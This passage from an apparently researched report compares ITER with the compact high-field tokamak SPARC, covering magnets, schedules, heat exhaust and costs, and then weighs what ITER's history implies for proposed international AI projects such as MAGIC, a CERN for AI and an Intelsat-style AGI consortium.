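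A stronger field also lets a plasma of a given size carry more current before it becomes unstable, and more current improves confinement and raises the density limit. SPARC's density limit would be about seven times ITER's. Its plasma would need to reach only 37 per cent of that limit, compared with 85 per cent of ITER's own limit for the ITER plasma.

| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Major radius | 6.2 m | 1.85 m |
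| Plasma volume | 830 m³ | about 20 m³ |
| Field at plasma centre | 5.3 T | 12.2 T |
| Highest field at the main coils | 11.8 T | 23 T |
| Plasma current | 15 MA | 8.7 MA |
| Confinement time | 3.8 s | 0.77 s |
| Fusion power | 500 MW | 140 MW |
| Projected gain | 10 | 11 |
| Time at full power | 300–500 s | 10 s |

SPARC's projected gain of 11 comes from the same scaling law as ITER's, so a small shortfall in confinement would sharply reduce it too. But SPARC's official goal is only a gain above 2, which Creely and colleagues expect even if confinement is 30 per cent worse than the scaling law predicts. They calculate a gain of 2.2 even if the machine never enters H-mode.

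SPARC also requires less extrapolation in some respects. Twenty-five JET plasmas in the H-mode database come close to SPARC's in the dimensionless ratios that physicists use to compare machines of different sizes. Its magnetic field also has a precedent in MIT's Alcator C, a small tokamak with copper magnets that ran at about 12 tesla in the 1980s.

### From a brittle material to a 20-tesla coil

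SPARC's magnets use a superconductor called rare-earth barium copper oxide, or REBCO. Researchers discovered it in 1987, and within a few years theorists were describing tokamak coils of nearly 20 tesla. But REBCO is a brittle ceramic, and manufacturers needed decades to turn it into a useful conductor, a flexible metal tape with a thin REBCO coating. *The SPARC Toroidal Field Model Coil Program* (Hartwig, Vieira et al., 2023) reports that tape of the necessary quality, quantity and price has become available only recently.

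"High-temperature" superconducting magnets still operate in extreme cold. SPARC's main coils will run at 8 to 17 degrees above absolute zero, compared with about 4 degrees for ITER's. The ability to run warmer matters in a compact machine because it has little room to shield the coils from neutrons, which will heat them during each pulse.

Between 2018 and 2021, MIT and CFS built a model coil at about 55 per cent of SPARC's scale. It weighed 10 tonnes and contained 270 kilometres of tape. In the first tests, in August and September 2021, it reached 20.1 tesla at the conductor and withstood a force equal to the weight of about 80 tonnes on each metre of the tape stack.

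Unusually, the coil had no insulation between its turns. In any superconducting magnet, a spot that becomes too warm starts to resist the current and heats up further, and this can spread through the coil. Operators of an insulated coil must detect this process, called a quench, quickly and drain the magnet's energy before the conductor burns. Without insulation, the current can avoid the warm spot by flowing into neighbouring turns. The designers hoped that this would spread the heat through the whole coil and make active protection unnecessary.

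The drawback is that the magnet charges slowly, because current also leaks sideways during charging. The model coil took about 65 hours to reach full field. Slow charging is acceptable for the toroidal field coils, which hold a steady field, but not for the central solenoid and the outer ring coils, so SPARC needs insulated HTS cables for those.

In October 2021 the team deliberately triggered the worst case by opening the circuit at 31,500 amperes, close to the current planned for SPARC's coils. The current jumped from turn to turn within about three seconds, as intended, but the heat did not spread evenly. Part of the coil burned in a tight corner, where the field was most concentrated. Several computer models had predicted this damage, but they disagreed about how the quench would develop.

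Hartwig and colleagues stress that they built the coil to reach 20 tesla, not to survive a quench, and that SPARC's coils have a different design. CFS paid for the work and holds the commercial rights, but the test established that large REBCO coils can reach that field. Passive protection failed in its hardest test. Protection matters more in SPARC because each of its 18 coils will store 316 megajoules, almost three times as much as the model coil at full field, and a damaged coil would be very hard to replace.

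Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy* describes newer tests of a full production coil, which lasted a month under SPARC's operating conditions. An independent panel working for the US Energy Department confirmed the results, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *SPARC magnet technology validated*. These tests provide much stronger evidence than those of the model coil, though testing one coil cannot reproduce the forces from neighbouring coils or from a disrupting plasma.

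### SPARC in late 2026

In 2020 Creely and colleagues planned four years of final design, construction and commissioning for SPARC from 2021, which would have it operating in about 2025. They called the schedule intentionally aggressive. CFS began installing the second half of the vacuum vessel in May 2026, according to an Interesting Engineering article reposted in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026). In October the company still aimed to switch SPARC on in 2027, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*, from the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3.

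SPARC is therefore about two years late. Its first plasma will not show what gain it can reach, because the operators plan short campaigns with helium, hydrogen and deuterium before they add tritium. CFS has also lowered its public target from a gain above 2, in the 2020 design, to a gain above 1, in the company blog post *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The Interesting Engineering article describes this as a machine that "produces more energy than it consumes", which confuses plasma gain with engineering gain, as happened with ITER.

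CFS had raised almost 3 billion dollars by the time of the magnet validation, and *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (Proctor, 2026) reported a further billion in July 2026. The total is a small fraction of ITER's roughly 30 billion euros, but ITER's money pays for long pulses and tests of tritium breeding that SPARC will not attempt, while CFS's also pays for early work on a power plant.

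Other groups are following the same route. In Shanghai, the start-up Energy Singularity achieved a first plasma in June 2024 in HH70, a small tokamak whose magnets are all HTS. HH70 shows that a company can build a complete set of tokamak coils from tape, but its field is far weaker than ITER's, so it provides little evidence about operation at 20 tesla. Hephaestus, a company founded in London, wants to reach a gain above 1 by 2030 with a plasma whose D-shaped cross-section is reversed, which should avoid ELMs. It is also developing an alternative to REBCO, which it calls slow to manufacture and expensive to scale up. In February 2026, the French trade publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur counted 66 private fusion projects of all types in an international database, including 35 in the United States and seven in China.

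### ITER's reply and the compact designers' answers

Barabaschi accepts that conventional superconductors forced ITER to be large, but he argues that its size also helps by spreading the exhaust heat over more surface. SPARC would produce 28 per cent of ITER's fusion power inside a plasma with about a tenth of the surface area, so the average load on its wall would be about three times as high.

The divertor is a harder problem. Exhaust heat reaches it in a thin layer, which becomes thinner as the field rises. A rough measure of the difficulty is the power crossing the plasma's edge, multiplied by the field and divided by the major radius. Creely and colleagues give a value of 191 megawatt-teslas per metre for SPARC. ITER's value would be 70 to 85, with 79 to 100 MW crossing its edge.

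SPARC's designers address exhaust heat partly with geometry and partly with short pulses. The machine has divertors at the top and bottom that can share the heat, and extra coils that adjust the magnetic field in them. A pulse lasts only 10 seconds at full power, so the surfaces do not have to withstand the load for long. These measures are reasonable for an experiment, but a power plant cannot rely on short pulses, so ITER's objection to compact power plants over exhaust heat still stands.

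Breeding tritium also sets a minimum size for a tokamak. Barabaschi says the blanket and shielding must be about 1.3 metres thick, and the inner side of the ring, where space is tightest, needs shielding too. In SPARC the inner edge of the plasma is only 1.28 metres from the central axis, so a full blanket there would leave no room for the magnets.

SPARC does not need a blanket because its successor, a power plant called ARC, is supposed to breed the tritium. Creely and colleagues described ARC in 2020 as about the size of JET, which had a major radius of about 3 metres and a plasma half-width of about 1 metre. This leaves about 2 metres between the plasma's inner edge and the machine's central axis. A 1.3-metre blanket would leave about 70 centimetres for the vessel wall, the coils and the solenoid, so ARC would need a thinner inner blanket, a larger radius or both. Its designers have long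 proposed a molten salt that breeds tritium and removes heat, but Barabaschi regards the corrosion it causes as a serious problem.

In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC and said the papers validated the plant's physics. Peer review can establish that the calculations are sound, but the plasma behaviour they assume still needs to be tested in SPARC.

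The criticism of short pulses applies less to plasma physics. Ten seconds is 13 times SPARC's confinement time, and simulations suggest that the current profile settles within about five seconds. Physicists could therefore learn a good deal about how a self-heated plasma organises itself, but much less about how walls erode, where tritium accumulates, or how cooling systems behave once they reach a steady temperature.

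Barabaschi thinks designers could save more by reducing heat loads and using ordinary stainless steel than by making reactors smaller. He still expects them to make future reactors more compact by adjusting the magnetic field and the proportions of the ring. He and CFS therefore disagree about how far to shrink the machine and which problems to solve first.

### Could ITER have waited or switched?

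ITER's conceptual design began in 1988, a year after REBCO was discovered, when nobody could yet make a magnet from it. The first important engineering study of a modern REBCO coil for a tokamak dates from 2011, about three years after factories began making ITER's niobium-tin. The 20-tesla coil came in 2021, two decades after ITER's designers had finished.

With hindsight, waiting might not have caused much delay. SPARC should take about nine years from the start of design to operation. At that pace, a project that stopped in 2001 and restarted with HTS in 2021 could have been running around 2030, four years before ITER's planned start. But seven governments would probably have worked more slowly than one company, and in 2001 nobody knew when suitable tape would exist. Waiting alone would also not have matured the technology. The price of REBCO tape fell by almost 40 per cent between 2018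 and 2021, and Hartwig and colleagues attribute much of the fall to their own large orders.

Switching ITER to HTS magnets after 2007 would have meant starting the design again. Doubling the field quadruples the magnetic forces, which ITER's coil structures could not have carried. At equal beta, a machine of ITER's size with a 12.2 tesla field would also produce 28 times ITER's 500 MW of fusion power, or 14,000 MW, far more heat than its walls could withstand. HTS magnets are useful because they make a machine as large as ITER unnecessary, and fitting them to the existing design would not have given that benefit.

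The members had another option that required no new superconductor. From the 1980s, American and Italian physicists had proposed small tokamaks with copper magnets and fields of 9 to 13 tesla. One of them, FIRE, would have had a radius of 2.14 metres and a projected gain of 10 for 20 seconds. Creely and colleagues think these machines would probably have reached breakeven, though as members of the SPARC team they have an interest in the high-field approach.

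Governments abandoned the copper designs because copper magnets use too much electricity for a power plant, and because they preferred to begin working with superconductors. ITER therefore had to test both a burning plasma and reactor-sized superconducting equipment. With a copper machine, researchers could have studied the plasma earlier and for less money while a separate programme developed better magnets. ITER's members lost this flexibility by fixing the design early. When high-temperature superconductors became available, the members had already spent heavily on a machine sized for the older magnets.

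### What only ITER can still test

If SPARC reaches its projected gain of 11, alpha particles will supply about 69 per cent of the plasma's heating, slightly more than in ITER at its target. SPARC would then beat ITER to a strongly burning plasma, probably by a decade or more. ITER's operators would still benefit, because SPARC could test ELM control and protection from runaway electrons years before ITER uses tritium. It would do so at 8.7 MA, closer to ITER's current than any tokamak now running can reach.

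ITER would remain the only machine under construction that is meant to burn for minutes at high power. After the 300- to 500-second pulses at a gain of 10, Barabaschi lists goals of 1,000 and 3,000 seconds at a gain of at least 5. ITER will also expose its breeding modules to neutrons from a fusion plasma and run water-cooled walls at steady temperatures. These tests justify finishing ITER because its core is mostly in place, but they would be a much weaker reason to start building a machine of this size today.

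What a failure of SPARC would mean for ITER depends on the cause:

- If the coils failed in a quench, ITER would be largely unaffected, because its niobium-tin magnets use a different and better-tested technology.
- If the divertor could not take the heat, the result would support Barabaschi's case for larger machines.
- If the plasma lost heat faster than the scaling law predicts, ITER would have reason to worry, since its own target depends on the same formula.

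ITER's remaining advantages also depend on when a compact power plant appears. Nuclear Engineering International reports that CFS expects ARC to supply the grid with 400 MW of electricity in the early 2030s. ITER will not start deuterium-tritium operation until 2039. CFS's date looks optimistic because SPARC is two years late and has not yet produced a plasma. However, ARC could be five years late and still start before ITER burns tritium.

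## What ITER can teach proposals for joint AI projects

Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have proposed several joint AI projects, often modeled on ITER or CERN, in which governments would pool money, computers and experts. How far ITER's lessons apply depends on how closely an AI project would resemble a fusion reactor.

### The proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on ITER and CERN. The project would give leading researchers large computing resources and access to the most advanced AI models, which belong to private companies. The researchers would work on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. Such research benefits everyone, so it tends to attract too little money. The paper warns that companies may refuse access because a researcher could copy their models, and that the project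 could draw safety experts away from the companies that need them most.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The proposed consortium would run the world's only advanced AI laboratory, and its members would ban everyone else from training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The staff would first try to build a provably safe model about as capable as those of 2023, and would attempt more capable ones only if they succeeded. The paper mentions ITER as a machine that no single nation can replicate. It does not discuss whether governments would accept the ban.

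The only proposal with a budget is *Building CERN for AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The project would develop trustworthy AI and strengthen Europe's economy. Programme directors would fund teams at universities and companies, and in-house staff would do the work that needs secrecy.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage describes a global "CERN for AI" and lists ITER among other possible analogies. Brundage, a co-author of the Ho paper and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to first secure the chips and data centres, then solve the main safety problems, then develop AI far beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute the benefits. He admits the idea still lacks a detailed plan.

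Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposal on Intelsat, the consortium governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would ban the most advanced training outside the project. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founding countries. Forethought published the proposal as work in progress, and its author does not plan to continue it.

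| Project | Members | Money | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Governments such as the US and UK, AI companies and civil society groups, with more countries later | No figure | None named |
| MAGIC | Open to all countries, perhaps led by the US and China | No figure | One secure facility in a neutral country such as Singapore |
| European CERN for AI | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | 30–35 billion euros in the first three years | A central facility and computing hubs in several countries |
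| Global CERN for AI | A small but growing group of companies and countries | No figure | Possibly several sites |
| Intelsat for AGI | US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, with others able to buy shares | Shares sold in stages to pay for successive training runs | Data centres in the founding countries, half of them in the US |

Another 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies on a verified deal between the United States and China. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040.

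Governments have so far agreed only to hold talks on AI, not to create a joint laboratory. China and the United States announced that they would resume official talks on AI, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between the two presidents, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The United Nations had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China also wants to build alternative institutions.

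### A machine that no member can afford

A tokamak with eight of its nine sectors cannot hold a plasma, so ITER's members had to build all of it or none. In 1998 no government was ready to pay for the larger design, so governments had a strong reason to share the cost. AI computing, by contrast, comes in units that a buyer can add, rent or resell. A data centre with half its chips can still do useful work, and the European blueprint includes plans to rent out spare capacity.

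The leading companies also don't need governments to share the cost. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 725 billion dollars of capital investment for 2026, much of it for data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about twenty times the cost of building ITER. The European project would spend about 25 billion euros on data centres over three years, which per year is a little over 1 per cent of what the four companies planned for 2026.

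Defenders of pooling can reply that costs are still rising. Forethought extrapolates that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and at that price even companies might want partners. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Something similar has already happened at ITER, where better magnets removed the need for such a large machine while its members were still building it.

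MAGIC's laboratory would be unique for a different reason, since the law would forbid all others. ITER has never had to stop anyone from building a tokamak, so it offers no evidence about whether governments could enforce such a ban.

The public benefit of safety research is a better argument for pooling resources than the price of the equipment. That benefit justifies joint funding, but researchers could spend the money in many places.

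### A goal that stays the same

ITER's designers set its main goal in 2001 as a single number, a plasma gain of ten. Physicists will be able to tell in 2044 whether the machine has reached it. AI safety has no comparable measure. Brundage comes closest by proposing that the project reach the top level of published scales, first for security and then for safety. The security scale is probably more reliable than the safety scale, because testers can try to break in.

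Measures of what AI can do go out of date quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in March 2026, the best model scored less than 1 per cent. By September the best score under comparable conditions was 62.7 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that models had led its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 60 times in eight years, the time between ITER's last two baselines.

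A safety project does not have to hold the lead, though, because some research can use older models, as Ho and colleagues point out. The plans to develop AGI depend much more on being ahead. To stay ahead, MAGIC would rely on its ban, and Forethought's project would rely on training runs three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. If the members of either project needed years to agree on a new plan, as ITER's members have, a company or country outside the project could overtake them.

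ITER's fixed goal let its members judge every proposed change against the same target, but it also committed them to one machine and the magnets of its time. The European blueprint proposes a reasonable compromise: each research programme has its own aim and ends after five to seven years. Even five years is a long time in AI, so directors would need the power to stop a programme early.

### Science that is ready for a machine

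ITER's designers had no full theory of turbulence, but they could use a formula that related the machine's size to its performance, although its uncertainty was large enough to halve the gain. AI has a rough equivalent, which relates the computing power used in training to a model's capability. Hausenloy and colleagues expect computing power to remain a good guide to capability, though they warn that better algorithms could weaken the link.

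Nobody has a similar formula for safety, so nobody can calculate how many chips or researchers would make an advanced system safe. The Centre for Future Generations cites OpenAI's admission that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for the safer kinds of AI their laboratory would develop.

ITER also began with open questions, and the design changes they caused explain only a small part of its overrun. But those questions were about how well a known type of machine would perform. An AI safety project would have to start before anyone knew which method worked, so a single large design would be a poor choice.

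Data centres are easier to adapt than tokamaks. The same chips can run a new algorithm the next day, whereas ITER's engineers had to fit new coils into a vessel they had already designed. But data centre equipment ages fast. ITER's members mostly have to buy their magnets once, while the Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years. If chips accounted for most of its 25 billion euros, replacing them would cost several billion euros a year for as long as the project ran.

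### Sharing results with rivals

All seven ITER members get the results, and a government that learns how to suppress ELMs gains little it could use against another. A trained AI model is more dangerous to share. It consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the whole model. An advanced model might help its owner attack computer networks or design a pathogen.

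The proposals therefore restrict sharing in various ways:

- Hausenloy and colleagues would cut the laboratory's most sensitive computers off from the internet, threaten staff who leak secrets with prison, and vet research before even members could see it.
- Brundage would test dividing knowledge of the methods among separate teams, so that no single person could leak all of it. He worries that too much secrecy would destroy outsiders' trust.
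- Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founding country a part, so that using them would take the consent of two thirds of the founders.
- The European project would give full members access to sensitive work and partial members access only to the rest.

These precautions make sense, but they reduce what a country gets for joining. Full access to the data for 9 per cent of the construction cost was one of ITER's main attractions.

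Safety research may be easier to share than the models themselves. According to Ho and colleagues, researchers can develop safety tests while using a model only through an online interface. A joint project could also build on existing cooperation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified even as cooperation on policy broke down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. If they are right, there may be more room for cooperation than American politicians assume.

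This cooperation has produced shared vocabulary, risk assessments and technical knowledge. The fusion study group of 1958 likewise got no further than exchanging reports and coordinating some work. Rivals could plausibly share tests and warnings about AI, but sharing their best models would require much more trust than ITER has ever required.

### Dividing the work

ITER's members divided the machine into parts and have fitted most of its core together, at great expense. Hardware should cause an AI project less trouble, because a data centre in Canada does not have to match one in France to within a millimetre, as neighbouring sectors of ITER's vessel must. Brundage expects that a project could spread some training runs over several data centres.

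Dividing the researchers is harder. Ho and colleagues think safety experts may work best close to the people who develop the models, and suggest that company researchers also hold posts in the project. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that moving everyone to one site is unnecessary and could slow progress. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be harder to secure than a single site. ITER hardly has this problem, because someone who stole from a coil factory would not get a working reactor.

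National interests could divide an AI project as they have divided ITER. The Centre for Future Generations warns that countries with too much influence over programmes would favour their own industries, so it wants countries to decide only on strategy. But it also suggests that countries hosting computing hubs could pay for their own infrastructure. Such in-kind contributions could recreate ITER's problem with its Domestic Agencies, whose work the central managers cannot direct. If the project accepts such hubs, it should at least have a contract that guarantees its share of the computing time.

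### Members that stay

ITER's members have stayed partly because leaving would save them little and none of them wanted to build an equivalent machine alone. A joint AI project would have a harder time keeping its most important member, the United States, which already has many of the leading companies and could carry on by itself. If it left, its researchers would take what they had learned with them.

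A Forethought proposal addresses the risk that the United States might seize the data centres once the project had developed AGI. It would place half of them in other countries and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. These precautions could work, but if each government could use the switches alone, a single dispute could stop the whole project. Under ITER's unanimity rules, a member can block a new plan but cannot switch off the machine.

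A ban on outside development would make leaving a joint project less attractive, if members could check one another's compliance. Hausenloy and colleagues would rely for this on cloud companies, which already track the size of the training runs on their computers. Rendall and colleagues are less confident: they see verification as a key issue and ask whether states would tolerate the monitoring it requires.

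Membership also doesn't guarantee funding. In 2008, Congress cut US funding for ITER almost to nothing, although the United States stayed in the project. ITER could absorb the cut because other work was further behind, but an AI project that lost a year's funding might never catch up.

### Design lessons

The table rates the evidence for six lessons that founders of an AI project might draw.

| Lesson | Rating | Main evidence |
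|---|---|---|
| Commit in stages | Supported by other cases, with some support from ITER | Intelsat worked under interim agreements until 1973. ITER's members signed for 35 years on the basis of an unfinished design and an unreliable price. |
| Pay mostly in cash | Supported by ITER and CERN | ITER's central body could not control the factories. CERN could compare its suppliers and deal with them directly. |
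| Give a central body authority over contracts and schedule | Supported by ITER | Agencies could block decisions, and progress improved after reforms. |
| Agree on rules for exit and expulsion | The need is supported by ITER, the remedy is conjectural | The members had no way to expel Russia. |
| Use several sites | Conjectural | ITER has many factories but only one laboratory. |
| Leave room to change method | Supported by ITER | Late coils and a new wall material were awkward to fit, and the magnets were impossible to replace. |

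Funding stages in a joint AI project must be long enough to plan around. The United States budgeted for ITER annually, which left gaps between designing parts and making them. CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding, according to the Centre for Future Generations. An AI project could instead fund one generation of chips at a time, or about four years, and hold a review before buying the next. The four-year interval is a guess, because no joint project has tried this.

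Cash may be harder to raise for AI than for fusion. ITER's members accepted the cost partly because most of the money went to their own companies. Much of an AI project's cash would buy advanced chips, which few countries make, so members would need another return, such as guaranteed computing time or cheap use of the finished models.

Central authority is also riskier in AI. A bad director-general at ITER can waste money and time, but whoever controlled a superintelligent system might gain power over the project's members. The Centre for Future Generations suggests a useful division, based on the European Space Agency, in which governments set the strategy and a director runs daily operations. Brundage adds that citizens chosen at random could make some of the decisions on risk, since they would have no company or country to favour. ITER's experience supports giving a director control over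 purchasing and schedules, but it offers no guidance on who should decide whether to release a dangerous model.

A project can also start too quickly. The Centre for Future Generations wants a joint AI project to use the legal form that let EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing body, begin work ten months after it was proposed. ITER's members took five years to get from the final design to the Agreement. But EuroHPC later struggled to hire specialists and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. ITER also had fewer than 200 staff when it began placing orders, and the results were poor.

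The European blueprint would let members suspend a country's votes, restrict its access to technology or expel it for passing on secrets. Such rules would fill the gap that the war in Ukraine exposed in the ITER Agreement. But they might put off countries that expected to be outvoted, and expelling a country that had already copied the weights would achieve little. Access controls therefore matter more in an AI project than an expulsion clause. Brundage also wants founders to discuss in advance how they would close a failed project. ITER's members planned for its shutdown, but they can end the Agreement early only if all seven agree.

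Whether a joint AI project should be split across several sites depends on which threat its founders fear most. A single site is easier to guard against theft, but several sites give more protection against seizure by the host government, which is the greater danger in Forethought's plan. Europe, which hosts ITER, has never had a comparable reason to seize the machine.

### How much can one project prove?

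ITER is in some ways encouraging. China, Russia, the United States and Europe are still building one machine together after years of war and sanctions. They have replaced weak managers, accepted harsh outside reviews and stayed slightly ahead of their latest schedule. MAGIC would need both the United States and China, and ITER shows that they can work together on a large technical project for two decades.

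But ITER has survived under easier conditions than a joint AI project would face. Its results have little military value, and no member was about to build a rival machine that would make the others dependent on it. ITER also had more time. Almost thirty years will have passed between the signing of the Agreement and the first research plasma, while a joint AI project that took even a quarter as long could start after the main decisions about AI had been made. ITER also can't be called a success yet, because it hasn't produced a plasma.

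A broader objection is that ITER is only one project, and there is no second ITER with cash budgets or a stronger director to compare it with. People also study ITER because it survived, while CERN's fusion plan never led to a laboratory and INTOR, ITER's forerunner, never went beyond studies. Anyone who looked only at ITER would overestimate how often such projects reach construction.

This objection is strong against forecasts, such as predicting from ITER that a joint AI project would cost five times its budget or last forty years. It is weaker against lessons whose causes are visible. If a treaty has no expulsion clause, members lack the option to expel one another whatever they are building, and a manager who cannot give suppliers orders will have trouble coordinating them in any field. CERN and Intelsat also independently support some of these lessons.

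The most useful next step would be to compare many joint projects, including those that failed before construction. Researchers could record how each one raised money, divided authority and handled partners' departures, and then see which choices were associated with failure. The International Space Station, which Brundage also lists as an analogy, would be a good one to include because its partners include Russia and the United States and it has been in use for more than two decades.
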